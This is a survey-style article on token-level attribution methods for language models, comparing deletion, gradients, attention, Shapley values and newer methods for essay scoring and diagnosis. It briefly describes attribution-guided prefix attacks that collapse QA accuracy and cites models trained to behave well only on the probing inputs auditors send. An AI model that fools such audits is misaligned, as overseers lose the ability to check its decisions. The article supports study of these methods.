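# Token-level attribution explanations for essay scoring, medical diagnosis and other high-stakes language tasks

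## Attribution explanations in question answering, scoring and diagnosis

A token-level attribution explanation gives each token in a text a numerical score for how much it influenced a language model's output. Tokens are the units in which language models process text, usually words or parts of words. A token gets a positive score if it raised the output, a negative score if it lowered it, and a score near zero if it made little difference. Phrases and sentences can be scored the same way. Programs usually display the scores as coloured highlighting over the text, known as a heat map or saliency map.

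Researchers have tried token-level attribution mostly on question answering and simple classification, such as labelling film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. In principle, it applies to any model that makes a decision from a text, such as one that grades essays, assigns diagnosis codes to hospital notes or shortlists job applicants. These tasks differ from question answering in ways that affect what a highlighted word can mean.

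### How the highlights arise

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) gives an example from SQuAD, a standard collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer is copied word for word from the paragraph. The passage says that after Genghis Khan's death, his son Ögedei took the title Khagan and extended it to his father, who was also "posthumously declared the founder of the Yuan dynasty". The question asks what title Genghis Khan received posthumously. The right answer is "Khagan", but the language model BERT picked "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The highlights computed for that answer included "posthumously declared". They suggest that BERT may have chosen the phrase because it comes just after "posthumously", which also appears in the question. They also direct the reader to the part of the paragraph where the mistake is easy to see.

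The most direct way to compute such scores is to remove a piece of text, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. If BERT became much less likely to pick the Yuan dynasty once "posthumously declared" was gone, the phrase would get a high score. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines influence in this way, counting tokens as influential if removing them would substantially affect what the model generates. Removal needs no access to the inside of the model, so it can be used on closed models, whose commercial interfaces expose neither of the internal signals that the other methods use, as *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out. However, it can take a lot of computation, since every deletion requires a fresh run. A text with pieces removed may also be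 unlike anything in the training data, in which case the model's output is poor evidence of how it processes the intact text.

Gradient methods take less computation than removing text. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the gradient is the rate at which the output would change if those numbers shifted slightly. One backward pass computes the gradients for all tokens. But gradients describe the effect of a very small change, while a teacher or doctor wants to know what would have happened if a sentence had not been there. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) criticizes gradients for measuring a change of the wrong size, and removal for measuring the right change on the wrong kind of input. Integrated gradients, a popular compromise, adds up the gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one.

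The last common approach is to read attention. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, compute weights that govern how much information each position draws from the tokens before it, so reading these weights requires no extra computation. But a model has many sets of them, called heads, which do different jobs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked a model for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report. One head put its weight on "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of the three field goals, while two others put theirs on seemingly unrelated parts of the report. A plain average mixes these patterns together, and such averages have proved unreliable. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead ran removal experiments on a set of training examples to learn which heads to count, then used attention alone on new texts. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) reports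 the usual finding that attention is simple but often unreliable, while gradients and removal give stronger signals.

These attribution methods all need a single number to explain. Essay scores and diagnosis probabilities are already numbers, but generated text, such as a paragraph of advice, must first be converted into one. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) does this by using, for instance, the text's probability or its similarity to the original output.

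### Faithful, plausible, supported

A heat map can look convincing and still misrepresent how the model works. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The paper's worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The judge mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning and bases a decision on it.

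Nobody can certify that an explanation is faithful by looking at the highlighted words. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. They also advise against using correct answers in such tests, because an explanation should be as faithful for a wrong output as for a right one. The remaining option is to change something and check whether the explanation predicted the result. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines an attribution as faithful if its scores predict the effects of a stated family of changes within a stated tolerance, and if the changed inputs are of a kind included in the model's training. Under this definition, faithfulness is always relative to a particular model and a particular kind of change.

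Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail in some cases, because an explanation simplifies what it explains, so they suggest asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or the reverse. Good results on SQuAD are therefore a reason to try a method on essays, but it still needs to be tested there.

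Two research communities use the word "attribution" differently, as Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) found in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support an output, as a footnote does, while contributive attribution finds sources that caused the model to produce it. The paper defines the contributive kind for documents in the training data, and an appendix sketches how to extend it to text in the prompt by considering what the output would have been without that text. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, apply this approach to passages supplied with a question. They imagine a model that misreads a fact and makes a false statement. Corroborative attribution may find nothing, because nothing in the passage supports the statement, but contributive attribution would find the misread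 sentence, which a person correcting the error needs to see.

Worledge and colleagues observe that a set of supporting sources stays valid if a different model produces the same output, so support does not depend on the model. A citation under a diagnosis can therefore show that the diagnosis is well founded without showing why this model arrived at it.

Text can also support an output without influencing it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a sentence in a programming manual that correctly says a certain command works in an older version of a software library. If the model's weights already encode that fact from training, deleting the sentence changes nothing, and the sentence scores near zero. They compared models before and after training on documents that held the relevant knowledge, and checked whether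 four attribution methods still ranked the same passages highest. For one model, LLaMA 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. The measure weights the top of the ranking heavily, so a swap in first place lowers agreement a lot, but the attribution scores clearly depended on what the model had already learned.

A low score can thus mean at least two things: the text is irrelevant, or the model had already learned its content in training. The second is likely in clinical use. The model can't have learned a patient's blood pressure from yesterday, but it has probably learned the content of a well-known treatment guideline. If a hospital pastes that guideline into the prompt, the guideline may score near zero even when the output follows it exactly.

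### What attribution exposed in question-answering models

Some of the best evidence that attributions can be useful comes from a study of models that gave correct answers for bad reasons. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) studied three systems that answered questions about images, tables and paragraphs. They used integrated gradients to score the words of each question, with an empty question as the baseline.

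The image system correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks were in a photograph of a building. Almost all the credit for the answer went to a few words such as "how" and "bricks". The system still answered "very" when the researchers changed "symmetrical" to "spherical", and when they asked how fast the bricks were speaking. Across the whole test set, it kept more than half of its accuracy when they deleted every word except "color" from the questions, and about 44% when they gave it no question at all. Much of its success therefore came from guessing a likely answer from the picture.

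They next used the attributions to build attacks. Since the image system relied on generic words, they put empty phrases made of such words, for example "in not a lot of words", in front of each question. Three of these phrases, taken together, cut accuracy from 61.1% to 19%. Three equally empty phrases made of words with low attribution, such as "answer this", cut it only to 46.9%. This comparison is the strongest part of the study because it tests the attributions as well as the model, and it showed that words with high attribution did affect the output more. For the table system, four phrases cut accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, while the low-attribution controls cut it only to 27.1%. This system also answered a question about which nation had won the most gold medals by picking the first row, which worked only because the table happened to list nations in order of rank.

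The results for paragraphs were weaker. Earlier work had shown that adding an irrelevant sentence can make a reading system answer incorrectly. Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 1,000 attempts to mislead a system this way. When the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective to which the system gave high attribution, 63% of attempts failed, compared with 40% of the rest. The attributions helped predict which sentences would mislead the system, but they left much unexplained.

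These three models are old, and their particular blind spots are weak evidence about current ones. But other models showed the same pattern. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) deleted the questions from several test sets and found that models still returned some correct answers. Deleting the questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, lowered the score for word overlap with the correct answer from 58.7 to 30.4.

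The method assumes, as Mudrakarta and colleagues state openly, that most people are experts at answering questions. Attribution shows which words influenced the model's answer, and people can use their ordinary competence to judge whether those words should matter. Anyone can see that "symmetrical" should matter and that "in not a lot of words" should not. Such judgments are much harder to make in essay scoring and diagnosis.

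### From answers to judgements

In automated essay scoring, a model reads an essay and assigns a grade, ideally according to a rubric, a written description of what each grade requires. "Interpreting a diagnosis" can mean two different tasks. In one, a model reads clinical text, such as an admission note or a discharge summary, and assigns a diagnosis, a risk level or one of the standard codes that hospitals use for billing and statistics. In the other, the diagnosis already exists and the model explains it in words to a patient or a clinician. For the first task, it is natural to ask about influence, such as which lines of the note produced a code. For the second, the reader mostly needs support for what the model says. Worledge and colleagues make a similar division for health care. Clinicians who ask a medical system questions need citations of evidence, while influence helps developers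 trace errors, and a summary of clinical notes may need both.

The answer to a SQuAD question appears in the passage, so a reader can check it there. When Pafla and colleagues asked people to explain their own answers to such questions in writing, 60 of the 82 explanations copied or paraphrased the source text, which was enough to explain the answer. An essay does not contain its own grade, so highlighting its best paragraph does not show why it earned a 4 out of 6 rather than a 5. The reader has to get from the text to the judgement using the rubric, or medical knowledge for a diagnosis, and a heat map does not show that step. A teacher and a model can agree on which sentences matter and still disagree on the grade.

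The tasks also differ in how evidence is spread through the text. In question answering and summarising, it tends to be concentrated in a few sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues called a sentence relevant to a statement if removing it changed the statement's probability at least twofold, and found that few sentences usually qualified, even in long contexts. In one of their examples, two sentences out of 98 seemed to account for most of the response. A good essay's grade is unlikely to depend mostly on two sentences, because evidence of vocabulary, organisation and control of grammar is spread throughout the essay.

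It is hard to say how much this matters for attribution, because the closest available comparison uses film reviews. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, ran the same methods on SQuAD and on IMDb film reviews, using Llama 3.1 8B. For each method, they measured how much of the model's confidence in the correct output remained after they blanked out the highest-scoring tokens, and again after they blanked out all the other tokens instead. The method's grade is the second figure minus the first, which is high when the highest-scoring tokens are both necessary and sufficient.

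| Method | SQuAD | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| DePass, which splits the model's computation into parts | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation, the paper's own method | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Every method in the table did much worse on reviews than on SQuAD, except random choice, which was poor on both. On reviews, DePass did worse than random choice. The columns are only loosely comparable, because a review has just two possible verdicts and the right one mostly survived even random deletions, which leaves less room for differences between methods. But we would also expect that robustness when a text repeats its point many times, and essays and long clinical notes are probably more like reviews than SQuAD paragraphs in that respect.

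Sometimes the evidence is that something is missing from the text. An essay may lose marks because it never states a thesis or considers an objection, and a doctor may rule out an infection because the note doesn't mention a fever. Attribution methods score only the words that are present, so a heat map can't show an omission, and its reader may wrongly conclude that some sentence lowered the grade. Relations between parts of a text are also hard to show. Jacovi and Goldberg note that heat maps assume each part contributes independently. But a contradiction between the second paragraph and the fifth depends on both, and fever, headache and a stiff neck together point to meningitis far more strongly than any one of them does alone.

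Experts can disagree about the correct essay score or diagnosis, whereas disputes over SQuAD answers are largely about wording. Two trained teachers can read the same essay with the same rubric and give it a 3 and a 4, each with decent reasons, and clinicians can differ over a diagnosis or over which code fits it. This doesn't affect tests of faithfulness, which need no correct answer, but it makes comparisons with human judgement harder to interpret. If the experts would highlight different sentences, a model's highlights may match one expert and not another, and the mismatch alone does not show which of them, if any, has made a mistake.

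Finally, students can change their writing in response to published attributions, whereas the passages in a question-answering dataset stay the same. If the highlights show that "in conclusion" raises the score, more essays will include it. The prefix attacks on question-answering models used attributions to find which words strongly affected the output, and a student who wants a better grade can do the same. Clinicians may learn which phrases trigger a code, and patients may learn which symptoms to mention. This is not bad in itself, since a student who adds evidence after seeing that it raises the score has learned what the teacher hoped to teach. Adaptation improves the essay as well as the score when the model was responding to something that deserved credit.

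### Influence, legitimacy, usefulness

Suppose a scoring model gives an essay a 5, and the heat map marks "in conclusion" as one of the main reasons. This raises three separate questions.

- **Influence:** did the phrase move the score? This is a question about the model, and experiments on the model can answer it, for example by deleting the phrase and scoring the essay again. No opinion about good writing comes into it.
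- **Legitimacy:** should the phrase have moved the score? Here the rubric decides, as clinical evidence would for a diagnosis, and people with the relevant training have to apply it. A rubric that rewards organisation might allow a signpost some small credit. It would hardly allow a whole grade.
- **Usefulness:** does showing the highlight help anyone to decide better? A teacher might catch more wrong scores with it, or might wave them through because the explanation looks thorough. Only a trial with teachers can tell.

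A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. The image system did rely on "how" and should not have, and the attribution was valuable because it revealed this. An attribution can even be useful when the highlighted words had no influence on the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although every highlight would be false as an account of the model. Conversely, highlights computed from the model may not help users. In the experiment by Pafla and colleagues, people who saw such highlights were not significantly better at spotting wrong answers than people who saw no explanation.

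## Choosing what to explain and how to compute it

Whether a sentence influenced an essay's score depends on which number counts as the score, what text the program uses for comparison, how finely it divides the essay, and how it shares credit between sentences that jointly affect the score. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, so a heat map means little unless its maker states the choices behind it.

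### The number to explain

Many scoring models compute a probability for every grade. The simplest target to explain is the expected score, the sum of k × p(k) over all grades k. If an essay has a 20% chance of a 3, a 50% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 5, its expected score is 4.1. The expected score can change slightly with the probabilities even when the reported grade stays at 4. It also treats every step on the scale as equal, which the writers of a rubric may not have intended.

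A student who wants to know why the essay got a 4 rather than a 5 is asking about the log-odds between those two grades, ln(p(5)/p(4)). A student who needs to pass cares about ln(P(pass)/P(fail)). Suppose the pass mark is 4, and deleting one bold comparison from the essay changes the probabilities like this:

| | Full essay | Without the comparison | Attribution to the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
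| Chance of a 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Chance of a 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | |
| Chance of a 5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Expected score | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Log-odds of a 5 over a 4 | −0.51 | −1.25 | +0.74 |
| Log-odds of passing | 1.39 | 2.20 | −0.81 |

Because the comparison makes both a 3 and a 5 more likely, its attribution is zero for the expected score, positive for a 5 and negative for passing. All three attributions are correct, but a student near the pass mark who saw only the first would not learn that the sentence lowers the chance of passing.

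The same thing happens with real models. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) examined which words in a description of a person led Llama 3.2 to predict that the person was a "liberal" or a "conservative". The first prediction traced mainly to "Columbia" and the second to "the South", so explaining only one prediction would not have revealed the words behind the other.

For a diagnosis, the natural target is usually the log-odds of one risk level over another, and the attribution scores depend on which two levels are compared. A history of smoking might make both high and moderate risk more likely at the expense of low risk. It would then get a large score if the target compares high risk with low, but a score near zero if the target compares high with moderate. Most models convert a raw score for each option, called a logit, into probabilities so that the log-odds between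 two options equals the difference between their logits, and the other options' logits don't affect it.

Generated text needs an extra step. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call a function that turns text into a number a scalarizer, and their framework, MExGen, offers six of them. One needs the model's probabilities. It takes the original output y, of length ℓ, and averages the log-probability of its tokens when the model reads an altered input x:

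S(x) = (1/ℓ) × Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

The other five need only the model's text output. The model writes a new output for each altered input, and the program measures how similar it is to the original output, for example by comparing the representations that the language model BERT gives to the words in each.

The choice of scalarizer changes the explanation a good deal. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues explained a small model's news summaries, the ranking of input passages based on log-probabilities had a correlation of only 0.43 to 0.58 with the rankings from the five text-only scalarizers (1 means the same order). The text-only rankings had correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 with each other. The researchers recommend log-probabilities where they are available, because these explanations held up best across different measures of change in the output. In a survey of 88 machine-learning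 practitioners, however, 57% thought the BERT-based explanations reflected the model better and 35% favoured those based on log-probabilities, though the survey measured plausibility rather than faithfulness.

A long answer mixes many claims. If a model writes a paragraph of advice, the probability of the whole paragraph depends on its tone and layout as well as on the diagnosis. Cohen-Wang and colleagues made each sentence of a response a separate target, which lets a clinician get an explanation for only the sentence that names the disease.

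### What to compare the text with

An attribution compares the real text with a baseline in which some of the text is absent, and methods differ in how they make it absent. MExGen deletes it and closes the gap. Cohen-Wang and colleagues leave a sentence in place but block the model's attention to it, so the rest of the text keeps its position. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, tested methods that replace a sentence with end-of-text markers and one that replaces it with words predicted by a second language model.

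Each option can distort the result for an essay. Deletion shortens the essay, so if the model rewards length, every sentence gets some credit regardless of its content. Deletion can also remove what a later "This shows that" refers to, and in a clinical note, deleting "no" can reverse the meaning. Masking preserves the length but leaves unfamiliar gaps in the text. Replacement keeps the text fluent, but the new words have their own strengths and weaknesses, and someone also has to check the second model that generates them.

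An invented essay has three sentences: a claim A, evidence B that supports the claim, and filler C. A program deletes every possible combination of these sentences and scores what remains.

| Sentences kept | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.8 |

The filler adds 0.2 wherever it appears. If it does so only by making the essay longer, replacing it with different filler of the same length would leave the score unchanged, so its attribution would be zero instead of 0.2. Replacement measures what would happen if the student had written something else. Deletion measures what would happen if the student had written less, which is the useful comparison for a complaint that the model rewards padding.

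Changing the baseline can even change the sign of a score. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which switching from an all-zeros baseline to an average input flipped the sign of most features' scores, even though the method, model and input stayed the same. They do not count this as a fault, since researchers who use different baselines are asking different questions. It becomes a fault when researchers leave the baseline unnamed or present the result as the only possible one.

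### Tokens, phrases or sentences

Deleting a single token from an essay is usually too small a change to be informative. The text still makes the same argument, so the score hardly changes, and any change may come from the broken grammar. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* argues for using sentences because a sentence is the smallest unit that expresses a complete thought. In grading, however, a single sentence may contain both a strong point and a bad grammatical error, and their effects on the score can cancel out.

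MExGen scores sentences first, then divides only the most important ones into phrases or words and scores those. This saves many model runs when a few sentences account for most of the output, but fewer on a typical essay. The automatic rule selects the sentences with the highest scores, so it never divides the ones that lowered the output most. When the output is a grade, those are often the sentences a student needs to know about, and a user would have to select them by hand.

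Other methods produce token scores, which a program must then combine into sentence scores. Adding them up favours long sentences and averaging them favours short ones. Positive and negative scores can also cancel out. If one phrase in a sentence contributes +0.5 and another −0.4, the total is 0.1, which makes the sentence look unimportant. Adding absolute values gives 0.9, which makes it look important but hides the direction of its effect.

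Deletion losses are not additive. In the three-sentence essay, deleting the claim lowers the score by 2.4 and deleting the evidence lowers it by 1.6, but deleting both lowers it by only 2.6. A heat map showing 2.4 and 1.6 side by side therefore attributes a total of 4.0 to the two sentences, although the whole essay scores only 2.8 more than an empty page.

### Dividing the credit

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this double counting. Imagine adding the sentences to an empty page one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the score rises when each sentence arrives. A sentence's Shapley value is its average rise. For a set N of n pieces, with v(S) as the target when only the pieces in S are present, the value of piece i is

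φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the pieces in S come before i.

In the invented essay, the evidence B comes first in a third of the orders and adds 0.2. It comes second after the claim in a sixth of the orders and adds 1.6, and second after the filler in another sixth and adds 0.2. In the remaining third it comes last and adds 1.6. On average, B adds 0.9. The same method gives 1.7 for the claim and 0.2 for the filler, and the three values add up to 2.8.

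| | Claim A | Evidence B | Filler C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Loss if deleted alone | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 4.2 |

The evidence has a Shapley value of 0.9, but deleting it lowers the score by 1.6. On an empty page, the claim adds 1.0 and the evidence 0.2, but together they add 2.6, which is 1.4 more than the sum. Shapley values split this bonus equally between the two sentences, while the deletion loss for each sentence includes all of it, because removing either one removes the whole bonus. A student deciding what to cut should use the deletion losses, and an examiner who wants to say how much of the grade each sentence earned should use the Shapley values. Neither row shows that the evidence adds little without the claim, so the program has to report the bonus of 1.4 separately.

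Repetition has the opposite effect. If an essay states its claim twice and once would have been enough, deleting either statement doesn't change the score, so both get a deletion loss of zero. Shapley values give each statement half the credit. Clinical notes contain a lot of repetition, so deleting one statement at a time could make the most important finding in a note look irrelevant.

Computing exact Shapley values requires scoring every combination of pieces, which takes 2ⁿ model runs for n pieces. If each piece is a sentence, that is 8 runs for three sentences and about 33.5 million for a 25-sentence essay.

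Integrated gradients divide the credit in a different way, along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Sarpong and Commey show why the integral is needed with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply and then flattens out. It rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so a plain gradient at that point would make x look nearly irrelevant. Integrating the slope from 0 to 1 recovers the full 0.993. A scoring model's output can be flat in the same way when the model assigns one grade a probability close to 1.

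In a language model, the xᵢ are the numbers that represent each token, and a token's score is the sum of the scores for its numbers. As with Shapley values, the token scores add up to the difference between the real output and the baseline output. This gives users an easy check, because a sum that falls short means the program took too few steps. Walker and Ewetz used 20 steps, as did Liu and colleagues. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so the user needs the model's weights. The method also assumes that the model behaves sensibly at points partway between a baseline and a word, although these points don't correspond to any text that someone could write.

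### Faster methods for language models

A program can try a random sample of the 2ⁿ combinations and fit a simple formula to the results. In the procedure Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe, the program deletes each sentence with probability one half, records the target, and repeats this some dozens of times. It then finds the weights w for which w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ best predicts the recorded values, where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it was deleted. These weights are the attributions. The formula is called a surrogate model, and it assumes that the effects of sentences roughly add up.

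For the invented essay, the best-fitting line through all eight scores has weights of 1.7, 0.9 and 0.2, the same as the Shapley values. The line misses each score by 0.35 because it can't represent the bonus for having claim and evidence together. If the program deletes only one sentence at a time, the fitted weights become 2.4, 1.6 and 0.2. Which of the two answers the program approximates therefore depends on how many sentences it deletes at once.

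This matters for MExGen, whose version of the procedure deletes only a few units at a time. LIME, the older method it builds on, uses thousands of runs by default, while MExGen uses 5 or 10 per unit, or 125 to 250 for 25 sentences. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also adapted Shapley values to consider only combinations of neighbouring units. On summaries and SQuAD questions, both the LIME-based and local Shapley versions identified influential text better than a standard Shapley-based program with at least as many runs. Deleting one unit at a time did almost as well. On SQuAD with Llama 3, for example, the LIME-based version scored 56.4, the local Shapley version 57.0, single deletion 54.9 and the standard program 38.5. Simple deletion may be good enough for tasks like these, but the comparison did not include essays whose sentences depend on each other, which are a harder case.

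#### Learned attention weights

AT2, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, learns how much each attention head should count towards an explanation, and does most of its computation in advance. It gives each head a weight θ, multiplies this by the head's attention from the output to a sentence, and adds up the results to score that sentence. Learning the weights takes 2,000 training examples with 32 deletions each, or about 64,000 model runs. After that, explaining a new text takes less than half the time of a single run. AT2 performed about as well as fitting a new surrogate for every text, which took between 32 and 256 runs. At those rates, AT2 needs less computation overall after somewhere between 250 and 2,000 essays, so it suits an examination board better than a teacher with one class.

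AT2 needs access to the attention weights, or to the internal states needed to recompute them. It also relies on the same heads being informative for every text. Weights learned on a general set of instructions worked about as well as weights learned on the task itself, which gives this assumption some support, but the tasks were summarising and question answering. In grading, the whole output may be one digit, so an exam board would have to check that the learned weights still work.

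#### Jacobian Scopes

Of the methods here, the one by Liu and colleagues needs the least computation, a single backward pass. It measures how much a tiny change in each token could move the model's final internal state in a chosen direction v. The Jacobian matrix Jₜ describes how the final state responds to token t, and the token's influence is the length of the vector vᵀJₜ. v can be chosen to track the logit of a particular word, the change that would most alter the whole set of probabilities, or the model's confidence. To explain why an essay scored 5 rather than 4, a user could set v to the difference between the vectors that the model uses to compute those two logits.

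On two benchmarks and six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, the better of the two targets that don't require choosing a word beat the strongest older gradient method in 10 of 12 comparisons, mostly by less than 10%. Integrated gradients won one of the other two. In one example, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 for the forward pass. Like any gradient, the result only describes the effect of very small changes. It is also a length, which is never negative, so it can show that a sentence affected the grade but not whether the sentence raised or lowered it.

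#### HETA

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, tackle the problem that a gradient can be near zero although a larger change would matter. Their score for token i is

Attrᵢ = Mᵢ × (β × Sᵢ + γ × Iᵢ)

M traces attention through the layers to estimate how much information from the token could reach the output. S measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes near the token. I measures how much masking the token changes the model's predictions. In the experiments, β and γ were both 0.5. HETA's scores are never negative. HETA needs full access to the model, one masked run per token, and the curvature estimates. The paper acknowledges that the method is slow and uses a lot of memory on long texts. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers computed curvature in only the last six layers.

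HETA's reported gains are very large. On one benchmark with GPT-J, it scored 10.3 for faithfulness, while the best rival scored 2.05. But the paper describes the evidence labels in its own dataset as human annotations, when they came from GPT-4o and GPT-5. It also reports values between 4.25 and 5.10 for HETA's agreement with those labels, although the measure, as the paper defines it, cannot exceed 1. Until someone explains this, HETA is a poor choice for a decision that a person may appeal.

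The table compares the costs for one essay of 25 sentences.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Can it show what lowered the grade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one sentence at a time | Output | 26 runs | Yes |
| Exact Shapley values | Output | About 33.5 million runs | Yes |
| Fitted surrogate | Output | 32 to 256 runs | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | About 20 forward and backward passes | Yes |
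| AT2 | Attention weights | Under half a run, after 64,000 for training | Only if some heads have negative weights |
| Jacobian Scopes | Weights | One forward and one backward pass | No |
| HETA | Weights and attention | One masked run per token, plus curvature | No |

### When a closed model returns only text

Many schools and hospitals use commercial models that return only an answer, so the main option is to delete tokens and measure how the answer changes. This method doesn't need a scalarizer when the answer is a grade.

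A printed grade is too coarse to show small effects reliably. Deleting the filler from the invented essay lowers the expected score by 0.2, but the printed grade may well stay the same. If the provider lets the model sample its answers at random, a user can score each version many times and take the average. With the probabilities from the first table, where the essay's expected score was 4.1, single grades have a standard deviation of 0.7, so measuring the difference between two versions with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 400 runs of each. For an essay of 25 sentences, with one version for each deletion, that comes to more than 10,000 runs. Large effects take far fewer runs to find, so a user running a text-only audit can realistically pick out the two or three sentences that matter most but should not claim to rank the rest.

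For written feedback, MExGen's text-only scalarizers apply. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* describes a method that does not even need to run the closed model when producing an explanation. It first collects many prompts and responses from that model and trains a second network to tell genuine pairs from mismatched ones. A third network then learns to select the prompt sentences that make a given part of the response look genuine. The paper calls this observational rather than causal, because it shows which sentences usually go with such a response, not what would happen without them. The method also seems better suited to feedback than to grades, because a bare "4" gives the network little to match with the essay.

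A simpler method is to ask the model which parts of its input mattered, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues did by having models rank them. MExGen's rankings for Granite 3.3, with log-probabilities as the target, scored about twice as high on a deletion test as the model's own rankings. For the much larger DeepSeek-V3, the scores on one dataset were close, at 14.1 for MExGen and 13.5 for the model. Newer models may do better still, but their rankings would need the same test.

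Deletion is useful in a dispute because anyone who can send texts to the model can run it, so the explanation need not come from the company that built the model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend allowing such an outside party many queries and letting it choose them. The choice matters because, as Sarpong and Commey describe, researchers have trained models that discriminate on real inputs but behave well on the odd-looking inputs that LIME and similar methods generate. An auditor who uses natural replacements is harder to fool in this way than one who sends essays with words missing.

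### Reasoning written before the grade

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a grade may depend on the essay mainly through that reasoning. Suppose the reasoning includes the sentence "The writer supports the claim with a relevant statistic." If a program deletes the statistic from the essay but keeps the reasoning, the grade may barely change, because the model can still read about the statistic. This test measures the statistic's direct effect. If the program instead has the model reason again from the shortened essay, the grade may drop. This second test measures the total effect, which is usually what matters for a student or patient, but the program has to average over several runs because the reasoning varies between them.

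Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to attribute a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to sentences of its reasoning as well as to the input, and it again outperformed gradients and averaged attention. These attributions show which step of the reasoning the answer relied on. Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, also traces the reasoning back to the input. It applies an ordinary attribution method to every sentence the model generates, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each sentence add up to 1. Then it multiplies the influences along each path from the input to the answer and adds up the paths.

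For example, suppose 0.2 of the influence on an essay's grade comes directly from the claim and 0.8 comes from one sentence of reasoning. Of the influence on that sentence, 0.25 comes from the claim and 0.75 from the evidence. The evidence has a total influence on the grade of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the claim has 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. A method that counts only direct influence would give the claim 0.2 and the evidence 0. If A is the matrix of direct influences, the total over all paths is A + A² + A³ + …, which equals A(I − A)⁻¹.

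Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using arithmetic word problems padded with irrelevant sentences. It spread credit over the relevant sentences better than direct attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. It also did better in every deletion test, but the average gains were smaller, at 11% on two datasets and 16% on the word problems.

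CAGE's assumptions fit arithmetic better than grading. It treats influence as something that adds up along paths, and it discards negative influence because negative values made the totals unstable. But reasoning about an essay is full of criticism. If a sentence leads the model to write "the second example is irrelevant" and lower the grade, that sentence may be missing from the result or appear there with no sign that its effect was negative. CAGE can help find the passages that the reasoning used, and a deletion test can then show whether each one raised or lowered the grade. If the provider hides the reasoning, only a passage's total effect on the grade can be measured.

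### Biases of the methods themselves

Different methods often highlight different words for the same output. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since methods with different baselines measure different things. But some methods also tend to highlight certain positions or words regardless of what the model does.

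Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, isolated these preferences with a task that no model could learn. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, and labelled them at random. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT as classifiers, ten times each on every dataset, and recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked highest. Since neither position nor symbol predicted the label, an unbiased method should have spread its top choices evenly.

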